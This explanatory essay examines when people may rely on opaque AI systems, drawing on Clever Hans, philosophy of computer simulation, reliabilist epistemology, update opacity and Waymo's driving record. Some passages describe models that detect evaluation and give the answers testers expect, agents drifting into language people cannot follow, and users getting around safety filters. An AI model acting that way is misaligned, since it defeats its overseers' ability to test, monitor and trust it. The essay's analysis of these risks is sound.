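# Relying on AI abilities that no one can yet explain or audit

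## The gap between what AI systems do and what anyone can explain

Most prominent AI systems today are neural networks, programs that get their abilities by being adjusted to fit large amounts of data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The best-known kind are large language models, which produce text and computer code. Such a system may translate a contract or write working software even though its makers cannot say how it does so or on which inputs it will fail. People act on the outputs anyway, and whether they are justified in doing so is disputed. The dispute is older than language models. Psychologists in Berlin had a version of it in 1904 about a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, and philosophers of science later had much of the same dispute about computer simulations.

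The gap begins with how engineers build these systems. They lay out a network of simple arithmetic units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value. The weights start out random. The engineers then choose a body of data and a score. For a language model, the score at first measures how well it predicts the next piece of a text. A training program runs examples through the network, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would improve the score, shifts all the weights slightly in the better direction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a file of weights, billions of them in a large model.

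People write a neural network's layout, the score used in training and the training program, but they don't write the rule the finished network uses to add two numbers, and no line in the file corresponds to that rule. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that engineers design the rules of training but not the resulting behaviours. When a conventional tax program gives a wrong answer, someone can trace it to a line of code, read it and correct it. The difficulty of explaining a network is separate from secrecy. If a company publishes every weight, anyone with enough computing power can print out every multiplication, but could use the printout to answer almost none of the questions a user would want to ask.

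### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by a Mr. von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, and answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed to add, read, name musical tones and know the calendar. He also answered strangers when his owner was away, which made a trick seem unlikely. In September 1904, thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf, reported that they had found no intentional signals. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, a question the group had deliberately not addressed.

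Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran most of the decisive tests that October and November. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders to test whether he needed to see the questioner.

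| Task | What Pfungst varied | Right answers when so | Right answers when not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | Questioner knew the number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | Questioner knew where it hung | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | Questioner knew the sum | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a requested number, in blinders | Hans could see the questioner | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

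Hans took his cues from small movements that questioners did not know they were making. After asking a question, they bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads slightly upward, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew this, he could make Hans fail by suppressing the movements, or make him respond at will by producing them.

The story separates behaviour, competence and reliability, which discussions of AI often confuse. Behaviour is what an observer can record a system doing, in a test or in use, such as Hans tapping seven times after someone asks for three plus four. Competence is the underlying ability that people infer from the behaviour, including how it carries over to cases nobody has tried. The spectators saw Hans's behaviour correctly but inferred the wrong competence. He was remarkably good at reading movements, including some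 that a circus manager had missed, but this didn't help him with a sum that nobody in the courtyard could do. Reliability, the rate at which a system is right, therefore means little until someone states the range of cases. Hans was right at least nine times in ten in most of the series where he could see a questioner who knew the answer, but he was guessing when he couldn't see such a questioner.

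An explanation is an account of how a system produces its behaviour that lets one predict what it will do in new conditions. Pfungst's account meets that standard. It implies that Hans should fail with a canvas wall between him and the questioner, and get worse as the light goes in the evening, and Pfungst recorded both. For a neural network, a complete explanation exists so far only on a very small scale. OpenAI trained small networks in which most weights were zero, and found in one of them the few connections that close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the right mark, single or double. Part of this circuit registers which mark opened the text, and another part copies it to the end. The circuit still works with the rest of the network removed, and the network fails at the task without it. These networks were much smaller than the leading models, and large parts of their computation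 remained unexplained. (Research that explains networks from their internal activity goes by the name of interpretability.)

Verification means establishing that a particular output or property is correct, and it doesn't require an explanation. Anyone who can add can confirm that seven taps is the right answer, but this doesn't show whether the next answer will be right.

In an audit, someone able to report a failure examines whether a system has the ability or property claimed for it. The result depends heavily on which question the auditors ask and how tightly they control the test. The September group asked whether tricks were involved and answered that question correctly. Von Osten at first supplied blinders that were too small. In 39 of 108 trials with them, the observers could not tell whether Hans had peeped around the edge, and in those trials he was right 72% of the time. Von Osten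 counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it look as though Hans could answer correctly more than half the time without any visual signal.

The same failure has turned up in software meant to diagnose illness from recorded speech. An earlier study, cited by Jouaiti and Ma (2026) in *All I Hear is Noise*, detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent stretches of one set of recordings. The cue was probably a difference in microphones, rooms or background noise between patients and healthy speakers. Jouaiti and Ma checked five other collections for similar signs by comparing classifiers' results on full recordings with their results on the silences alone. They used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With one common way of encoding the sound, a classifier for dysarthria (a speech disorder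 caused by poor muscle control) scored 0.87 on full recordings and 0.90 on silence. For depression, the score was 0.74 on both. But in one of two Parkinson's collections, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.46 on silence, and the dysarthria collection has only fifteen speakers, so a few voices could change its result considerably. The results are strong grounds for suspicion about these datasets, but weaker grounds for suspicion about any particular diagnostic system.

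Training makes this kind of error likely because it rewards whatever raises the score. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) uses Hans to show that a system may learn whichever cue is rewarded, even if its trainers intended something else. The paper draws the same lesson from a familiar anecdote about a tank detector that had actually learned to recognize the snow or the trees in the photographs. The historical details of that anecdote are shaky, as the paper acknowledges, but the cases of Hans and the silent recordings are documented.

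### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when a person cannot follow it, and many later writers start from the definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for justifying the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on the person as well as the process, and it can change as the person learns more.

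Humphreys was responding to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works out, one step at a time, roughly how a mathematical model behaves. Humphreys answered that before the 1940s no one could automate the path from a theory to its application so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to people. Now the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce them, and science has to evaluate methods that exceed human abilities.

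Humphreys briefly compared this with a mathematical proof. One mathematician may regard a step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to count, so which elements are relevant depends on the person. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) develops the comparison further. Mathematicians can survey a proof by going through every step that matters, and on Durán's reading this is how they justify the result, but nobody can survey a sizeable algorithm in this way.

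The definition fits neural networks, even though every multiplication in them can be inspected, because of the word "relevant". Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would yield only "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature. A record of everything a language model computes has much the same problem. The elements that would justify an answer, if there are any, belong to a level of description that researchers mostly do not yet have. Users of a trained network also lack the support that a simulation gets from starting with equations somebody chose for a reason, because the network does not start from an explicit theory of its subject.

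Schliesser holds that the opacity in question is relative to the responsible agent, the person who must decide or answer for the result. He was replying to a reader of *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026), who pointed out that he did not know how his refrigerator worked either. That might suggest the definition is too broad, but when a refrigerator breaks, a repairer can usually trace the fault. With language models, Schliesser argues, neither users nor engineers can survey the steps in real time, and it is far from obvious that they always could afterwards. People therefore learn less from errors than they should. Investigators of an air crash have a flight recorder and the wreckage, and Schliesser sees no equivalent for a language model.

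Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers use this record to find mistakes. But the record is useful only to the extent that it matches the process that produced the output. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* raises the possibility that training makes reasoning look more careful without making the computation any more visible.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, think the problem is getting worse. Their editorial "A narrowing window to understand AI" appeared in *Science* in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, but don't ask that anyone understand every parameter. They think people can catch some risks early with only a partial understanding.

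Horvitz and West name three trends. First, AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding. Horvitz and West call the result operational opacity and propose that such systems also produce explanations people can examine. Second, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) increasingly communicate with one another and may drift away from language people can follow, a problem called interactional opacity. Third, agents that stay with a person for a long time build detailed models of that person's preferences and fears, so AI systems come to hold more knowledge about people while people understand the systems less.

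The editorial is an argument, and TechRadar reports no figures for how fast understanding is shrinking. The first two trends are forms of opacity in Humphreys's sense, since both add steps that nobody examines. The growth of models of people is a different problem, closer to the case of Hans, who observed his questioners better than they observed him. Horvitz and West worry that a model that detects it is being evaluated could give the answers its evaluators expect, and they ask for tests that more closely resemble real use. They also fear that people will gradually stop wanting to understand.

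### Two meanings of "world model"

Some of the hardest questions about competence concern "world models", a phrase with two senses. An implicit world model is a representation of some domain that a network may form while training on another task. For example, a language model trained only to predict text might internally track the positions on a board while it continues the written moves of a game. A learned world model is a whole system that engineers train to predict how an environment will change. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, but uses "explicit" for models with an internal simulator of the environment.

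For the implicit sense, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a test, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if an intermediate stage of its computation represents the robot's state on a floor plan of the room, and if this simplified state is enough to determine the robot's motion. Further conditions rule out cases where such a stage is a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Saying that the network uses a world model partly explains how it works, but good driving alone would not establish this, because the network could steer well using some other cue.

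*World Models* (2026), a survey, defines a learned world model as a predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. A network with weights θ estimates the probability p<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) of the next state, given the present state s<sub>t</sub> and an action a<sub>t</sub>. Feeding each prediction back in as the present state produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted states or video frames. An observer can compare a rollout with what really happens without examining the network's internals. But the network is as opaque as a language model, and the comparison does not show whether it has formed an implicit model of, say, solid objects or has only picked up how they usually look on video.

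### Where the three positions part

There are three main views on when a person may rely on an opaque system, that is, act on its outputs. On the track-record view, a good enough record of correct outputs justifies reliance, whether or not anyone can explain the system. Durán defends a version of this view called computational reliabilism. On the view that trust needs reasons, the user needs grounds for the particular output or knowledge of the mechanism behind it, as well as a good record. On the checking view, the system's workings do not matter if someone can independently verify that the output is correct.

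The views disagree most about untried cases. Hans had succeeded in public for months, and a believer in track records would say that his trials covered too narrow a range. An opponent would reply that nobody could have known which range mattered without some idea of how he did it. The views also disagree about rare, grave errors. Humphreys later argued that a single egregious mistake can destroy a claim to reliability even when it barely changes the success rate, and Durán tries to answer this objection. The checking view has the problem that some outputs take too long to check. A sum takes a second, but it may be impossible to check a medical forecast until it is too late to act on it. When a system does fail, neither a drop in its success rate nor a check showing that one output was wrong is enough to identify what to repair.

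## The view that a good track record is enough

People accept a pocket calculator's square roots without knowing how it computes them, because calculators have a long record of being right. On the track-record view, people can accept a neural network's outputs for the same reason. Philosophers call the general idea process reliabilism. Alvin Goldman set it out in 1979, arguing that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Someone who counts correctly is justified in believing that two and two make four, even if she can't say why counting works.

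### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied Goldman's idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. By their definition, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation. The definition doesn't require the person to see inside the simulation. Durán and Formanek borrow an example from Goldman to show what reliability adds to a single good result. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's will be good too, but a lucky one from a bad machine does not.

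Durán and Formanek argue mainly that requiring researchers to follow every step of a computation before believing its result leads to scepticism. No human can follow all the steps of a large simulation, so under this requirement researchers could not justifiably believe the results of any large simulation, and they would have little reason to run simulations at all. They therefore drop the requirement and look for justification in things that people can establish from outside the computation.

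Goldman's version does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is too lenient for science, because it cannot account for all the work researchers do to test their methods. A researcher who calls a simulation reliable needs grounds for saying so, and those grounds must also be reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

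Durán and Formanek describe four sources of grounds for trusting a computer simulation. The first is checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements. The second is building models with different structures and seeing whether the results agree. Marco Ajelli's team did this with two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other grouping them by area. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5 to 10% more of the population falling ill. The other two sources are the past successes and failures of the techniques involved and the judgement of experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement rather weak on its own.

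Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and Durán means by this a tendency, which a tally of past results can only suggest. The evidence for the tendency consists of what Durán calls reliability indicators, and he sorts them into three kinds:

- **Technical performance** includes accuracy, error rates, the quality of the data and how well the algorithm tolerates changed conditions. A bad history counts here too. The software of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing, and the machine had no backup mechanism to prevent them.
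- **Scientific practice** covers the expertise of the people who build the algorithm and whether it puts sound concepts and theories to work.
- **Social scrutiny** covers debate, replication and testing by the communities that must accept or reject the outputs.

Durán does not think accuracy is enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier tells two groups apart. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because it has no connection to what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime. He also doubts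 that the score would hold for a larger and more varied set of photographs, though someone who thinks a good track record is enough could raise the same objection.

Computational reliabilism demands more than past success, but it is also harder to apply. Durán gives no weights for the indicators and accepts that they may conflict, so two careful people could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. Language models are an awkward case because their makers do not build in an explicit theory of medicine or law. Most of the evidence for relying on them therefore has to come from performance and outside scrutiny.

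### Medicines without a known mechanism

The best-known precedent is in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before pharmacologists worked out how it acts. Nobody is yet sure how lithium steadies mood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs and argued that medical theories about why treatments work are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so doctors who insist on an explanation may choose a treatment that makes sense over one that works. He wanted regulators to ask for evidence that an AI system is accurate at a particular task, and to restrict it to that task.

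Durán's chapter gives a more recent case, in which BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a second version that makes a similar suggestion from data analysis alone, with no biology built in. He says researchers should not take that suggestion at face value, but could be justified in believing it once they had fitted it into what they know of the disease and clinical trials had supported it. Most of the justification would then come from checking the output rather than from the algorithm.

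The precedent from medicine shows that people can be justified in using something they cannot explain, but that justification depends heavily on how drugs are tested. Aspirin is the same molecule in every tablet, a trial fixes the dose and the group of patients, and a manufacturer that alters the molecule can't use the old trials to keep selling it. By contrast, companies frequently alter AI systems, and people use them for tasks that nobody tested.

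### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers try a system on n independently chosen cases and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make the result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

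| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower or even zero. Whether the limit is low enough depends on how many people will use the system. After 3,000 clean trials, a clinic that plans to use it on fifty patients faces at most about a 5% chance of seeing any failure. A company that plans to offer it to millions of people has much weaker grounds for confidence from the same evidence.

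The calculation also assumes that the trials and future cases are random draws from the same pool. Even if Clever Hans had given a thousand correct answers to questioners who knew the sum, that record would have put no limit on his failure rate with questioners who did not. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. IBM reported accurate results in the United States, though Durán notes that critics found many of its claims inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of the outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgement. The doctors may have been wrong in some of those cases, but a hospital in Denmark clearly could not have assumed that the American results would hold there. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

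It is often unclear which group's success rate applies to a case. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that one could compare a diagnostic system with human doctors across the whole population, in one community, or among patients with a particular disease. The system might do better than the doctors in one group and worse in another, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer any of these comparisons, so a patient who belongs to all three groups can't tell which success rate to rely on. Knowing how the system works would help, because it would show which differences between patients affect the output.

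### When the system changes

The bound applies to the system that the testers tried, and a system in use rarely stays the same for long. Developers have good reasons to update it, such as dataset shift, where the world changes and no longer matches the training data. In Hatherley's example, a celebrity is diagnosed with a rare illness and many more people see their doctors about it, so a system trained when few patients asked about the illness starts to do worse. Retraining on new data can fix this, but it can also change the system's behaviour in unintended ways. Even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

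Suppose a doctor enters a patient's details into an AI system and receives a diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same relevant details for a second patient and receives a different diagnosis. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for the problem that experts cannot explain why the current version's output differs from an earlier version's for the same input. The newer diagnosis is not always better, so the doctor can't simply defer to the latest version.

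An update can therefore do harm even if it improves the average. Suppose a system is right on 950 of 1,000 test cases, and an update fixes all 50 errors but introduces 30 new ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, but the new errors fall on cases the old version got right, where experienced users may have learned not to double-check. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 920 out of 950, or about 97%. Hatherley also cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates could sharply reduce the performance of people working with a system until they relearned when to rely on it.

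A reliabilist can answer that developers should test every new version. Strictly, though, the track record restarts from zero with each update. That seems too harsh for a small correction, since most of the old record must still count for something. How much it should count depends on how far the system's behaviour has changed, which update opacity makes hard to judge. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply computational reliabilism to people and AI systems working together. They treat past performance as one indicator among several, and they want developers to report how stable performance is under updates. Such reports would show users when an old record has lost its value, though users would still need to build a new one.

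### Rare but egregious errors

A success rate counts every failure equally, however bad it is. Humphreys objected to this in a 2020 talk, calling rare, egregious mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors", or SIS-errors. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspects until it misidentifies one person. The police may catch the mistake if they have DNA evidence, but if the program's output is the main evidence, an innocent person could go to prison because the program had an excellent record.

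Durán also discusses the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, which ended about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software tried to convert a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, but the number was above 32,767, the largest value the format can hold. The same software had worked on Ariane 4 and in all the tests for Ariane 5.

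This case is less damaging to the track-record view than it looks, because Ariane 5 flew differently and Ariane 4's flights were not a record of the relevant cases. However, nobody realised that the difference mattered until the rocket was destroyed. The engineers could have found out beforehand by analysing the code, as Durán says. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a large neural network.

Durán takes the objection seriously but denies that one SIS-error always means the user must stop relying on a system. If a random glitch caused the error, the user was unlucky and may keep relying on the system. To find out, the user can run the system again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic.

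This test works for a machine with an occasional hardware fault, but it is less useful for neural networks. A network that always computes the same output from the same input will repeat every error, so its users can almost never blame an error on chance. Most language models, however, choose their words partly at random. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some question one time in fifty, a second run will look fine 98% of the time, and the user will dismiss a fault that will recur.

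Durán makes three further proposals for systematic errors. When conditions change, users should suspend their reliance only under the new conditions. A face-recognition program may become unreliable at a border where travellers wear masks but remain reliable elsewhere. People similarly trust their eyes on a clear day but not in fog. When the evidence for reliability was wrong, as with Wu and Zhang's accuracy score, users may keep relying on it only until better evidence is available, and must then revise their view.

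The last proposal deals with evidence that nobody thought to look for. A drug-monitoring system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán wants doctors and other experts to scrutinise critical outputs like this one and to have the authority to overrule earlier judgements about a system's reliability.

Durán is right that one grave error need not discredit a good record. Baricitinib can leave patients more vulnerable to other viruses, which is especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems. It makes more sense to exclude those patients than to reject everything BenevolentAI produces. Users can also account for the severity of errors without redefining reliability, by requiring a longer record where an error would do more harm. For example, a possible failure rate of one in a thousand is acceptable for film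 recommendations but not for radiation doses.

But the kind of error a system makes is also evidence about how it works, and a success rate leaves this out. If a child adds two numbers and is wrong by one, she has probably slipped. If she answers "Tuesday", it is doubtful that she was adding at all, even if her previous hundred answers were correct. Durán can take account of this, since his proposals involve working out what went wrong, but only when somebody is able to do so. This was possible in his main examples, where investigators traced the fault in Ariane 5 and the cause of the NarxCare error was easy to understand once someone looked. But Durán also quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says that when a deep learning system fails, people don't know whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a changed environment. Durán recommends different responses to these faults,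 so his reply needs at least a rough explanation of each failure.

Durán's proposals also apply mostly after an error. They give users sensible rules for narrowing or withdrawing their reliance, but little reason beforehand to expect that the next error will be mild. Durán concedes that the proposals probably won't cover every case, and he describes the appeal to expert scrutiny as a partial return to a human-centred theory of knowledge. His reply explains how to revise trust in a system, but it doesn't show that a track record alone can justify relying on an opaque system where a single failure would be disastrous.

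### Waymo's driving record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, offers a real test of both the view that a good record is enough and the reply to it. Its cars depend on neural networks to interpret the road, and their record is unusually large. By the end of June 2026, they had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates that they were in 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. Those figures imply about 3 such crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 for human drivers. For crashes causing any injury, Waymo (2026) estimates 841 fewer, a reduction of 82%.

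These are the company's own figures, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, counted 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The percentages differ partly because the two analyses count different kinds of crash.

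The reasoning behind the rule of three also works for small numbers of failures, so a record with only three serious crashes can support a conclusion. The 95% upper bound on the number of such crashes to expect over that distance is about 7.8, which is less than a seventh of the human figure (taking the human figure as exact). A passenger who knows nothing about how the cars work therefore has good grounds for thinking they are safer than an average human driver on the kinds of road this record covers.

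Waymo's record is weaker evidence about freeways. In its data through December 2025, Waymo described its human benchmarks as rates for surface streets. Analysts had also pointed out that the data come from urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

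On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

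Nobody crashed, so the incidents did not affect Waymo's crash statistics, and in that respect they resemble Humphreys's SIS-errors. They were serious because workers could have been hurt. Durán's proposals fit the regulator's response quite well. The error recurred, so it was not bad luck. The department suspended the cars on freeways, where they had failed, while Waymo kept providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem. It can't show this with crashes per mile, because a car may drive many miles without meeting an active closure. The relevant measure is how often the cars respond correctly when they meet one.

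The events earlier in the year are a harder case for Durán. Similar incidents on May 18 had already led to a restriction, corrective action and a nationwide pause. Waymo gradually brought back freeway rides from late July, and the department says the cars continued to enter construction zones despite the changes. Durán asks for indicators beyond a record of successes, and Waymo's formal safety review before deployment is one of that kind, but neither the review nor the repair prevented this. Unless Waymo can explain why the cars entered the zones, outsiders will have to judge the next repair by how the cars behave at many more closures.

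A  track record may also stop applying when the system is updated. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles are constantly changing, so the technology may now differ from what drove many of the recorded miles. He added that remote staff help the cars when they run into problems, so the record reflects the work of the cars and the staff together. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles. By the rule of three, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is safer than human drivers. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, so it would take about a month to drive that far.

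Showing that the new version is as safe as the fleet has been so far would take much longer. The fleet has had about 3 serious crashes in 271 million miles, so the new version would need to drive roughly another 270 million miles without one, which would take more than a year at the same pace. An update that tripled the rate of serious crashes would add only about one every three months, so it could go unnoticed for some time unless minor crashes also increased.

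## The view that trust needs reasons or a known mechanism

An engineer who knew why Waymo's cars drove into construction closures could say whether a repair removes the cause, and which other kinds of closure might lead to the same mistake. No one could learn this from the cars' crash record. People who think trust needs reasons see the same problem with opaque systems in general. They accept that a good record is some reason to trust a system, but they don't think it is enough.

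People who hold this view give three arguments for it. The first is about predicting failures in untested conditions, the second is about understanding the subject of a system's predictions, and the third is about having someone who can answer for the result. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### What there is to explain

The demand for an explanation is vague until someone says what needs explaining. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, register about 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. When physicists considered giving this job to neural networks, some called the change "a nightmare" because they wanted to check and understand the software discarding the collisions. The philosopher Kathleen Creel starts from this case in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* and distinguishes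 three kinds of knowledge that people may want about a program.

| Kind of transparency | What a person knows | A problem that is hard to spot without it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which rules turn inputs into outputs | Programmers patch a climate model until it runs, and the patches change the rules it follows |
| Structural | How the code carries out those rules | Standard cosmology software contained errors that nobody noticed until researchers compared two packages |
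| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | Cosmic rays corrupt the data stored in a balloon-borne telescope |

A person can understand a program's code without knowing how its data was produced. For example, some courts use software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, partly from the number of past arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased. Nobody could discover this just by reading the code, because they would need to know how the arrest data came about.

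Creel distinguishes the training algorithm, which engineers choose and understand, from the algorithm a neural network learns. Engineers lack functional transparency for the learned algorithm, meaning they don't know how it works as a whole, even in a small network where they can trace every unit's response to a picture. Critics of opaque AI mostly want this kind of knowledge.

Creel thinks that one kind of transparency can be enough for a particular purpose, so the demand for transparency is more modest than it first sounds. A doctor who wants to know whether a system relies on sensible symptoms needs functional transparency. An investigator looking into one strange diagnosis may only need to know what happened in that run.

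### Predicting failures that nobody has tested for

A record of past performance covers only the conditions people have tested, but a correct account of the mechanism also lets them predict what will happen in new ones. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, colourful patch that anyone can print and place in a scene. Image classifiers label a photograph containing the patch a toaster, almost regardless of what else it shows. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, uses the patch to illustrate how opaque systems can fail in strange ways. A developer could test a classifier on millions of ordinary photographs without finding this problem, because none of them would contain the patch.

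Brown's team had a rough idea of why the patch works. Training treats only one label as correct for each photograph, even if it shows several things, so the network learns to pick out whatever is most conspicuous. The patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. Even this partial explanation would have given a developer who thought of it beforehand a reason to look for such patches. A simpler case, which Durán also discusses, is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will call a husky in the snow a wolf.

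Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies the argument to language models in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that because developers don't know a model's mechanism, they can't reliably predict harmful behaviour and struggle to rule it out. For example, developers add filters to stop models giving out dangerous information, but users find ways around the filters, and developers can only learn of each trick by coming across it. Amodei thinks that if developers could see inside the models, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically.

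The argument is strongest for deception. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Suppose an honest model would pass every test, and so would a deceptive model that always recognises when it is being tested. A clean record is then equally likely from either model, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many tests there are. The rule of three doesn't help, because it applies only when tests and real use are drawn from the same pool. Real deceptive models would probably slip sometimes, so tests are still worth running, but a long clean record is weaker evidence of honesty than of skill at something like arithmetic.

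However, no one can yet provide such an explanation. In 2025 Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and Amodei would "bet strongly" on a dependable diagnostic tool for even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anyone who insisted on a known mechanism would have to do without the most capable models until then, and Amodei does not argue for that.

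An explanation also helps only if people use it properly. Ariane 5's engineers could read every line of the guidance software and still missed the fault. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) cites examples suggesting that transparency can lead people to overestimate a system's reliability. The predictive argument is therefore a good reason to want an explanation when conditions will change or a system might deceive its testers, but it is much weaker for a narrow, unchanging task that people can test thoroughly.

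### Understanding the subject

Scientists often want a model to help them understand a disease or the climate, as well as predict it correctly. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model's opacity is usually not the main obstacle to this, even though it seems obvious that scientists can't gain such understanding from a model they don't understand.

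Sullivan starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are segregated. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where it is when only 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

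Schelling's model shows how individual preferences alone could produce segregation, but not whether they did so in any real city. To establish that, researchers needed evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours actually drive where they move, and they gathered only limited evidence of this many years later. Knowing more about the program would not have helped, since the model gives the same insight on a computer as with coins. Sullivan calls the lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to explain "link uncertainty".

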